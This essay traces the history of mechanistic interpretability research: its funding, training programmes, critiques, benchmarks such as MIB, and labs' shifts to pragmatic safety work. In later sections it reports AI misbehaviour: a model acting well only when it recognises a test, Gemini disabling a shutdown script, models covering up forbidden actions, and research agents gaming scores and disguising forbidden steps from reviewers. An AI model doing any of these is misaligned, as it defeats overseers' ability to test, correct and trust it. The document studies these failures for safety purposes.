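Saphra and Wiegreffe write that effective altruist charities gave millions of dollars for this research, and the funders' records support the claim. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose, at the research group Eleuther AI, to study interpretability and hire others to help. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024) records $1,095,017 for David Bau, a professor at the university. Open Philanthropy gave Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard $1 million, partly to study whether language models form internal models of themselves as distinct agents. It also gave Nanda $70,000 for independent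 research. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024) lists $737,000 for a group under Atticus Geiger, partly for free course materials and a mentorship programme.

These five grants total about $5.5 million, close to the $5.4 million that Open Philanthropy gave twelve robustness researchers around 2021. The list isn't complete, so the totals can't show which field received more. But Open Philanthropy funded both fields, so it is hard to argue that interpretability researchers talked about catastrophe simply because a funder worried about it paid them.

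The two fields differed more in their funding for newcomers. Open Philanthropy gave $2,047,268 for the third MATS cohort, and Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) records another $2,641,368, naming interpretability as one of the programme's three fields. These grants paid for newcomers to spend months among people who worried about AI. The robustness grants mostly went to university researchers, who could train students however they liked.

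### Selection or conversion

MATS chose people who were already worried about catastrophe from AI. Rocket and colleagues told applicants that the ideal candidate wanted a career in AI safety "to mitigate catastrophic risk", though they encouraged others to apply too. In the discussion below the retrospective, MATS reported that mentors had rated the scholars' commitment to reducing AI risk at a median of 8 out of 10, with 85 percent scoring 6 or more. A 5 meant a scholar might change focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. The mentors didn't rate the scholars before they arrived, so these figures can't show how much anyone's commitment changed.

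In 2026 MATS gathered more direct evidence by asking about 2,200 applicants to rank the risks from AI and comparing their answers with a reference ranking. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that, of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with the reference, 15.1 percent were on mentors' lists of people they wanted, compared with 3.8 percent of the fifth who agreed least. This suggests that people who already thought as the programme did were more likely to get in. It doesn't show that they were more worried about AI, since someone could learn the expected order by reading the forums.

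ARENA, a training course in London, chooses participants partly for how likely they are to work on AI safety, and advertises mostly where people already know the subject. In early 2026, it surveyed its 29 participants on arrival and again at the end, about five weeks later. Their average confidence that technical safety research was the right career for them rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, while their confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 7.0. The career score had less room to rise, and career confidence isn't the same as fear of catastrophe, but the course evidently did far more to teach skills than to change participants' views.

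Without MATS, 24 percent of its winter 2023–24 scholars would most likely have done alignment research alone and another 13 percent with a mentor, which also points to selection. Another 21 percent would most likely have worked at a technology company outside alignment, though some of them may also have been worried about AI. These figures cover MATS as a whole, but interpretability was the subject of 52 percent of that winter's final talks.

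A programme that selects worried people can still matter a great deal if it keeps them from leaving the field. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78 percent were doing alignment research and 1.4 percent were working to make AI more capable. More than half of the alumni didn't reply, and they may have been more likely to have left the field. One respondent found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said they probably wouldn't have been as committed to a safety career without the people they met. In a 2025 MATS survey, alumni most often credited the programme with better skills, a stronger résumé and professional connections.

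These surveys start too late to detect some conversions. A physicist who became worried after reading a forum post about induction heads would already have looked committed when applying to MATS. Nobody seems to have counted such people. The available evidence therefore fits selection much better than conversion, at least for the period after newcomers joined a programme.

### What the newcomers had not read

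People who came to interpretability to prevent extinction often did not know the earlier research. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides started their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022. Nanda's guide traced activation patching to 2022, but researchers were using it on neural networks by 2020. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many parts in the hope that each has a meaning, became a craze in 2023, but language researchers had worked with similar ideas since at least 2018.

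The newcomers missed, among other things, a warning about probes, small models that language researchers had long trained to read information such as grammar from a network's activity. By 2019, these researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, so a probe that worked might show very little about the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that newer methods, including sparse autoencoders, have many of the same problems.

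The newcomers also overlooked some neuroscience. Olah's team had struggled with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, points out that neuroscientists had reported such neurons since perhaps 1998 and had suggested, perhaps as early as 1997, that a brain might represent more things than it has neurons. Interpretability researchers made little visible progress on the problem until 2022, when a study of very small networks examined this explanation in depth. Sharkey, himself an interpretability researcher, thinks knowing the neuroscience would have saved some time but not a huge amount.

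Relations with academics suffered when the newcomers began submitting papers to conferences. Older researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing known methods and ignoring years of work. But Saphra and Wiegreffe don't put all the blame on one side. Many language researchers didn't know the other community existed, and the newcomers may have taken their absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

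Some people in the alignment community also argued against publishing interpretability research because it might help companies build more powerful AI. This position follows naturally from a fear of catastrophe, but outsiders have fewer chances to check work that stays private. Keeping work private can also hurt researchers' careers. The most common publication among the MATS alumni was a LessWrong post, which many university hiring committees would probably ignore. At the end of the 2023–24 programme, more than 60 percent of scholars named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in safety.

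### How the label spread

Older researchers also had good reasons to call their work mechanistic, because funders were looking for people to support and students were looking for supervisors. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote a Cornell professor who found that incoming doctoral students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. As more researchers adopted the label, it came to cover all interpretability research, whether or not a paper made a causal claim or its authors worried about extinction.

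Something similar had happened to the word "safety" in robustness research, where a respectable technical problem made the word easier to use but also weakened its meaning. The process was reversed in mechanistic interpretability, where people worried about catastrophe made the field popular and others then joined for different reasons, such as curiosity or an interest in language. A student who encounters mechanistic interpretability in an ordinary university lab today may hear no more about catastrophe than a student working on CIFAR-10 did in 2020.

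The spread also helped repair some of the damage. Researchers from both groups began speaking at the same meetings, and some newcomers took up tools from linguistics. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* with Orgad, Barez and others, including people from the mechanistic community. They are concerned that much interpretability research has had little practical effect, and want to judge it by whether it informs decisions outside the field.

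Saphra and Wiegreffe also warned that the field could lose some of its researchers and much of its funding. The alignment community had begun to question whether mechanistic interpretability would prevent a catastrophe, and these losses could follow if it decided against the work. Saphra and Wiegreffe expected other researchers to continue out of scientific curiosity. The field would then survive, but it would no longer be much of a way into work on catastrophic risk.

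### An objection from within

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who shared the community's concern about catastrophe, wrote the best-known critique of interpretability research. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) examines the reasons people gave for expecting this research to prevent catastrophe and rejects most of them. Segerie argued that whatever someone wanted to achieve with interpretability, they could probably achieve it better without it.

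Charbel-Raphaël mainly criticized the hope that interpretability could catch deception, in which an AI behaves well while it waits for a chance to pursue other aims. Such an AI might not be thinking about betrayal when someone inspects it, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle. It could have learned only that obedience is rewarded while people are watching. Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of progress in interpretability, of which only the last two would help against deception. In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël thought the field had reached the second level.

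Listing everything a network can represent wouldn't solve this. If part of a network responds to pictures of guns, the network may be dangerous, or it may be good at spotting weapons. A model also has to represent lies to recognise them, so finding that representation doesn't show that the model is lying. Even understanding a network completely might not make it safe, since physicists know how atomic bombs work and the bombs are still dangerous.

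He thought that interpretability's best use was recruitment. It was a "honeypot" that attracted technical people, most of whom would then do better to work on something else. The numbers he collected suggested that few of them did:

- At the end of ARENA's course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability.
- Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, a safety organisation, drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons.
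- The interpretability places at MATS were among the hardest to win, and some people lost motivation after a rejection.

Charbel-Raphaël had himself gone into interpretability, by his own account without asking many questions, because he was looking for a way to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning. He recommended work on AI policy, tests for dangerous abilities and better explanations of the risks instead. He also praised research on adversarial attacks, which he thought contributed to a culture of safety, although that field had talked about catastrophe much less than the interpretability community had.

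In a later review of his own post, he wrote that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and that he had probably been wrong to fear that publishing interpretability research would do much to speed up AI. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. He had also noticed that rough introductions to interpretability held his students' attention better than carefully prepared classes on the risks, so he taught interpretability early in his course. This could plausibly lead students to take the risks seriously, because curiosity about networks would keep them attending until the course reached the argument about catastrophe, though he didn't say how many of them that argument persuaded.

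### The replies

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo rejected the whole approach in the comments. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that interpretability was the best hope of a principled understanding of neural networks. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it. His defence supports a strong field of basic research, but it doesn't justify 14 projects out of 16.

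Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind hoped that interpretability would provide new tools for other safety methods. For example, two AI systems debating a question in front of a human judge might be able to criticise each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. He also wanted researchers to try practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because they would fail if they had misunderstood the model. He pointed out that some of Charbel-Raphaël's objections apply to almost any attempt to build an aligned AI, since an AI might learn to fool any test that people train it to pass.

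*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a longer reply, concedes that in theory an AI could hide its deception so well that no inspection would ever find it, but argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such concealment. It also argues that no one would have to understand every neuron, because deception may be visible at a larger scale, just as engineers can check that a bridge is stable without following each crystal in the steel. The post offers these as plausible stories and doesn't rate any of them as more than 50 percent likely. The worry it takes most seriously is that dangerous AI will arrive before the tools are ready.

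Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued for monitoring as a defence against misuse, thought that broad interpretability methods could be useful without explaining much of a model, but that explaining a model from its smallest parts would have to succeed almost completely to be useful. He estimated that such an explanation would fill at least 200,000 pages for a model with a trillion parameters. By one measure, he estimated, the curve-detector work explained about half of what it needed to, and by a stricter measure far less.

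Together, the replies make a good case for keeping interpretability as one of several bets, but none shows that it deserved so many of the newcomers. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, read the post while considering a move into interpretability. It mostly didn't dissuade him, but he wished everyone making the same choice would read it first.

### The right danger and the wrong problem

Newcomers who know which danger they want to prevent still have to choose a problem to work on. Someone who fears a deceptive AI could study circuits, design tests, attack safeguards or help write laws, so other factors tend to decide the choice. Interpretability suited people with a background in mathematics, was fun, and had good teaching materials. It also came with a simple story about why it mattered, which was that people could find a dangerous AI by looking inside it.

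The training programmes could unintentionally strengthen this tendency. MATS chose its mentors first and then let them pick scholars, so a newcomer's options depended on what established researchers already did. Rocket and colleagues recognised that, with about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, too many mentors of one kind could change the direction of AI safety as a whole. The research plans were some protection, but a scholar could earn good marks with a convincing account of how a project might help, years before anyone could check whether it did.

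The community's shared wish to prevent extinction may also have made it easier for members to assume that their work served that purpose. Robustness researchers, by contrast, had to face critics like Gilmer and colleagues when they claimed that their work would improve security. Charbel-Raphaël complained that safety researchers celebrated small interpretability results on toy models more than they would have celebrated similar results from other methods.

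But open concern also gave his criticism force, because he could ask people whether their work reduced the risk of catastrophe, and most accepted that this was the right question. A researcher working on CIFAR-10 could answer such criticism by saying that the score had gone up. The argument continues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which attacks a more recent call for researchers to give up on full understanding and measure progress on practical safety tasks.

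The programmes reduced their emphasis on mechanistic interpretability. MATS found that 37 percent of the talks in its 2023–24 cohort were on the subject, and decided to lower that share and take more people to work on testing, supervising and controlling AI systems. By 2026, ARENA gave interpretability one week, the same as testing language models.

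## Interpretability acquires benchmarks

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, complained about the lack of practical results before Charbel-Raphaël did. In early 2023 he wrote twelve forum posts about interpretability from an engineer's point of view. He argued that people working on real alignment problems hardly used interpretability tools, and that poor evaluation might be the field's biggest weakness. Researchers often judged an explanation by whether it seemed right to them, or by a test made up for the occasion. By then, robustness researchers had been comparing scores on RobustBench for more than two years.

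Casper wanted interpretability researchers to test their tools on jobs an engineer might want done, such as predicting how a model will handle unusual inputs, editing the model to change its behaviour, or replacing it with a simpler program that does the same work. He was particularly interested in trojans, which are backdoors planted in a model. He thought finding a trojan was technically much like finding deception, because testers are unlikely to stumble on the situation that reveals either. Whoever plants a trojan knows the right answer in advance, as someone does in Olah's auditing game, so researchers can tell when a tool misses it.

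He also wanted to hold all tools to the same standard, however interesting or difficult they were. He listed practical results from papers that had nothing to do with circuits and asked readers how excited they would have been if circuits researchers had achieved them. He saw robustness as complementary to interpretability. Networks that are easier to interpret tend to be harder to attack, and vice versa, and he thought researchers could use adversarial examples to study how networks work.

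### Doubts about keeping score

Zach Furman wrote in a 2025 post that understanding deep learning "isn't a leaderboard sport". Furman agreed with much of Casper's diagnosis. Saliency maps, studies of single neurons and sparse autoencoders had each caused great excitement, then stalled when later work showed that many of the findings were noise, easy to fake, or true only in hand-picked cases.

Furman blamed habits borrowed from the rest of machine learning. Researchers improving an image classifier can follow weak hunches because public scores make the bad ones quick to rule out. Interpretability has no such score for how well researchers understand a network, so a bad idea can survive for a long time while others waste effort disproving it. As a warning, Furman cited an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple computer chip. Engineers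 know exactly how the chip works, but the methods produced plausible explanations that did not capture how it works.

Casper proposed better tests, while Furman urged more caution. Furman advised researchers to ask, before publishing, how they might be fooling themselves and which experiment would reveal it. In the comments on the post, someone who had worked on InterpBench, a set of small networks built to contain known circuits, suggested testing methods on networks whose workings people already know. Furman liked the idea, but noted that researchers can't be sure what a normally trained network has learned, and that a network forced to learn a particular procedure may no longer resemble a normal one. He thought the problem could be solved, but warned against chasing scores on such networks as carelessly as on an ordinary test.

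### How MIB scores a method

In April 2025, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe et al., 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which gave interpretability its own leaderboard. Several of the paper's many co-authors had links to the community that worried about catastrophe, including Geiger, whose research group had a grant from Good Ventures.

MIB ranks methods for explaining networks. It uses four tasks that language models can do:

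| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Finish "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract two small numbers |
| Simple multiple choice | Pick the letter of an answer that the question itself gives away |
| ARC | Answer multiple-choice science questions from school tests |

Four of MIB's five models are ordinary language models: GPT-2 Small and versions of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The fifth comes from InterpBench, so its correct circuit is known in advance. MIB therefore covers both sides of Furman's dilemma by including an artificial network that people understand alongside realistic ones that nobody fully understands.

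In the first of its two tracks, a method has to find the circuit for a task. It ranks the connections inside a model by importance. The evaluators keep only the top-ranked ones and overwrite the rest with activity from a different prompt, for example one with other names in it. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every connection overwritten. The circuit's faithfulness is

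$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the preference is 5 for the whole network, 1 with everything overwritten, and 4.2 for a circuit of the top 10 percent of connections. Its faithfulness is (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.8, so these connections account for 80 percent of the behaviour.

A method could do well at one circuit size and badly at another, so the evaluators measure faithfulness at many sizes and plot a curve. They take two scores from it. The first, CPR, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The second, CMD, is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. Here are two invented methods, measured at only four sizes:

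| Share of connections kept | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **CPR (higher is better)** | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| **CMD (lower is better)** | 0.10 | 0.28 |

If straight lines join the points, Method A's average faithfulness is 0.4 over the first tenth of the range, 0.9 over the next four tenths and 1 over the last half. Its CPR is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.90.

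Method B's faithfulness rises above 1 because its circuits leave out parts of the network that work against the right answer. B is therefore better at finding the parts that help the model succeed. Someone checking a model for danger would usually want method A, which is better at finding everything that affects the model's behaviour, since a part that suppresses a behaviour matters as much as one that produces it.

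In the second track, a method has to find where the model stores a particular intermediate result. To add 17 and 25, a person adds 7 and 5, gets 12, and carries a 1. A model might do the same. Suppose a method identifies part of the model's activity as the location of the carried 1. The evaluators run the model on 12 + 31, where nothing is carried, copy that part of its activity, and insert it while the model adds 17 and 25. If the method is right, the model should now leave out the carried 1 and answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that change the answer as predicted.

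This test is demanding because it requires a specific wrong answer. A method that merely damaged the model would produce various wrong answers, few of them 32.

### Which methods won

Mueller and colleagues found that two kinds of method did best at finding circuits. One estimates from gradients how much each connection matters, and the other learns which connections it can switch off. Distributed alignment search did best in the second track. It is a supervised method, so a researcher first specifies what information to look for and supplies examples of it.

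On MIB, the features that sparse autoencoders produce were no better than the model's raw activations for locating information. This result is important because so many people had worked on sparse autoencoders since 2023, and a newcomer who read only the enthusiastic papers might not have expected it.

Later in 2025, a workshop on language model interpretability turned MIB into a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on the competition and says its leaderboard will stay open to new entries. One entry, described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined existing circuit-finding methods. Its acknowledgements list the European Research Council grant DIALECT and the German Research Foundation, but no safety funder. A student could now enter mechanistic interpretability much as others had entered robustness research, by improving a public score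 on a problem someone else had set.

### What a high score has to do with danger

None of MIB's tasks involves deception, weapons or anything else that could hurt people, and Mueller and colleagues present better methods as useful for any application. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was just as distantly connected to catastrophe, and the same argument can be made for both benchmarks. If a method can't find where a small model stores the carried 1 in an addition problem, nobody should trust it to find where a large model stores a plan to escape human control. Success on the easier task is much weaker evidence than failure, as it was for robustness to small image changes.

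MIB is also further from the dangerous case than it may look, because both tracks begin with a behaviour or a piece of information that someone has already named. A person worried about a model's hidden goals doesn't know what those goals are and can't supply labelled examples of them, so distributed alignment search, the winner of the second track, would be hard to use. Sparse autoencoders were meant to find things nobody had thought to look for. MIB hardly tests that, so its findings about them are narrower than they seem.

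MIB also doesn't include an attacker. RobustBench's rule allowing only small changes to inputs was too narrow, but within that rule an attacker searched for the worst case. MIB scores are averages over ordinary prompts, so a method could top the leaderboard and still fail on the rare input that triggers a dangerous behaviour, or on a model that had learned to hide its reasoning.

### Google DeepMind gives up on full explanations

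The strongest criticism of sparse autoencoders came from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 working on them. In 2025 the team published negative results and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explained why the team had also stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks.

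The team had been measuring its progress on sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the model's activity while keeping few parts active. The reconstruction error fell, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been ideal but was out of reach, and the team had no way to tell how much error was acceptable for any purpose.

The team learned more from applying the tools to specific tasks. It had predicted, for example, that a detector built from an autoencoder's parts would work better on unfamiliar text, because each part was supposed to have a clear meaning, but the detector mostly did not. Attempts to make a model forget chosen knowledge also went poorly. The tools did help with open-ended discovery, such as finding that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a person or place. The team concluded that sparse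 autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify the amount of work going into them. These findings fit MIB's result and also support the suspicion that MIB did not test what sparse autoencoders do best.

Nanda and colleagues now advise researchers to choose a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a "proxy task", which can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. They ask researchers to check whether success at the task would change their minds about that progress. By that standard, lowering an autoencoder's error was a bad proxy task, and raising a CIFAR-10 score by half a point very probably was too.

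Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's activity that appeared when it recognised a test, and subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. This simple technique is called steering, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The interpretability result was directly relevant to a failure that could be catastrophic, since a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested could pass every safety test and still be dangerous.

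DeepMind's team also came to favour the simplest method that works. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a list of mathematics problems to finish and learned that it would be shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They found the explanation without looking inside the model, which strongly supports Casper's argument that complex tools shouldn't be judged by an easier standard than simple ones.

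They know that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss any competent liar. They tell researchers to keep looking for ways the measure could diverge from the goal, and to replace the task when it does. This is good advice, but a published leaderboard makes it hard to follow, because everyone who has invested in the old score has a reason to keep it.

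### Arguments over the change

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda called the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". The field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years, and many of them had joined because of that vision. In the comments on the DeepMind post, Dan Hendrycks wrote that he had been sceptical for years and that the outcome was foreseeable. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah.

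Another commenter thought the pivot was a mistake for a different reason: Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They think curious people will always do plenty of it, so the next researcher to join should probably lean towards practical work.

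*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that the two approaches won't coexist, because work that earns credit by improving a metric will crowd out the slower work of understanding a model, which has no comparable score. Something like this happened with CIFAR-10, where fewer researchers competed to explain adversarial examples than to get higher scores. But interpretability still had few researchers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 worked full-time on the pragmatic approach.

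Anthropic's interpretability team, which grew out of Olah's work, made a similar change a year after DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to fully understand networks and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text was going better.

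The reasons are more alarming than DeepMind's. Safety teams rely heavily on reading models' written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Models have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Anthropic already runs monitors based on the translation tools, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the translator may make up thoughts the model never had.

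In this case, researchers who left the original research programme moved closer to working on catastrophic risk. The robustness researchers who stayed with CIFAR-10 had a score to improve, but their field did not require them to state a long-term goal.

### Back to single neurons

Nick Cammarata, who had spent months on ten curve detectors for the Circuits articles, was among those who had not given up. In 2026, at the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata went back to the old images and neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence that first led it to sparse autoencoders.

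Neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs convinced much of the field that researchers must untangle a network before studying it. Cammarata now blames ordinary design flaws in InceptionV1 and weak tools for examining it. When he retrained the network with standard design improvements, at the same size and on the same data, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to between 99 and 100 percent. From early checks on the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of the cases he counted had one main job and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

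He is wary of these percentages because they depend on where one draws the line between one function and two, and on whether weak responses count. His essay argues for studying each neuron on its own terms, and he removed the overall figure from a draft. Early reviewers felt lost without it, so he put a rough number back and warned readers not to optimise it.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work and then returned to the reason people had wanted interpretability, which was to explain harmful behaviour and to anticipate it before it happened. A neuron's role on ordinary text doesn't settle what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried. The reply also noted that outsiders can't check whether the results hold for leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

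### Findings that nobody can certify

A benchmark can show that a method usually works, but a hospital or a safety team has to know whether a particular claim about a particular model is true. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that the field has no accepted way to establish this. Its main example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave plausible but contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper eventually showed that each was partly right, and that their methods had differed too much for a direct comparison.

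Small choices of method can greatly change the results. In activation patching, for example, the result depends on how researchers alter the prompt between the two runs and whether they measure the change in the model's raw scores or in its probabilities. Switching between these measures can change how the model's parts rank in importance. Lan and colleagues describe other familiar errors, similar to those in the neglected warnings about probes, including showing only favourable examples and not testing a method on a random network, where it should find nothing.

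One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and failed experiments at any time, with guidelines developing slowly from these posts. Much of this checking already happens on forums and chat servers, where it is easily lost. The proposal doesn't include a pass mark, because a study could meet every guideline and still be wrong. Robustness researchers had a similar problem with guidelines until AutoAttack gave them a standard automated way to test defenses. Interpretability has no standard automated way to try to break an explanation.

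### When AI agents can raise the score

A machine can work on a problem that has a reliable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, flattery of the user, jailbreaks and power-seeking. Each problem had three to five benchmarks. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, tried them, and shared the results on their own forum and leaderboard. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one processor, and a run could last up to 48 hours.

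On each benchmark, the agents were scored by what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result their method closed. Improving from 60 to 80 percent, for example, closes half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so they couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

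For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers never saw their results and couldn't revise anything, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. But the comparison is fair in another sense, because agents are cheap enough to run many times. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing and a researcher cost $150, so a laboratory that wants 150 attempts at a measurable problem will not hire people to make them.

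The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise. Adversarial training against a single kind of image change had the same weakness.

Monitors found the agents cheating, as human competitors sometimes do, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, or described a forbidden step in a way meant to get it past the reviewer.

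The implications are uncomfortable for newcomers, because a student who learned research by improving an entry on RobustBench or MIB has practised the part of the job that agents now do cheaply. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what they find. The human parts of that arrangement require judgement about what to measure, which people who enter a leaderboard don't have to exercise because its designers have already made that choice.

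Training on scored problems still has some value. People who have seen their own results fail under a better test are well placed to notice when an agent's results won't hold up either, and someone has to design the tests. As a compromise, DeepMind's team suggests that people early in their careers pick a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days, and then ask whether it was the right task. The team prefers this to pure curiosity, which it thinks takes more experience to do well. This approach gives students quick feedback from a score while requiring them to keep checking whether the task serves its purpose.

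The agents could work only on problems that had a benchmark. Some failures are too new or rare for anyone to have measured, and others may appear only when a model works alone for days. Chen and colleagues hope to build tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a test, but someone would first have to find those examples and recognise them as dangerous.
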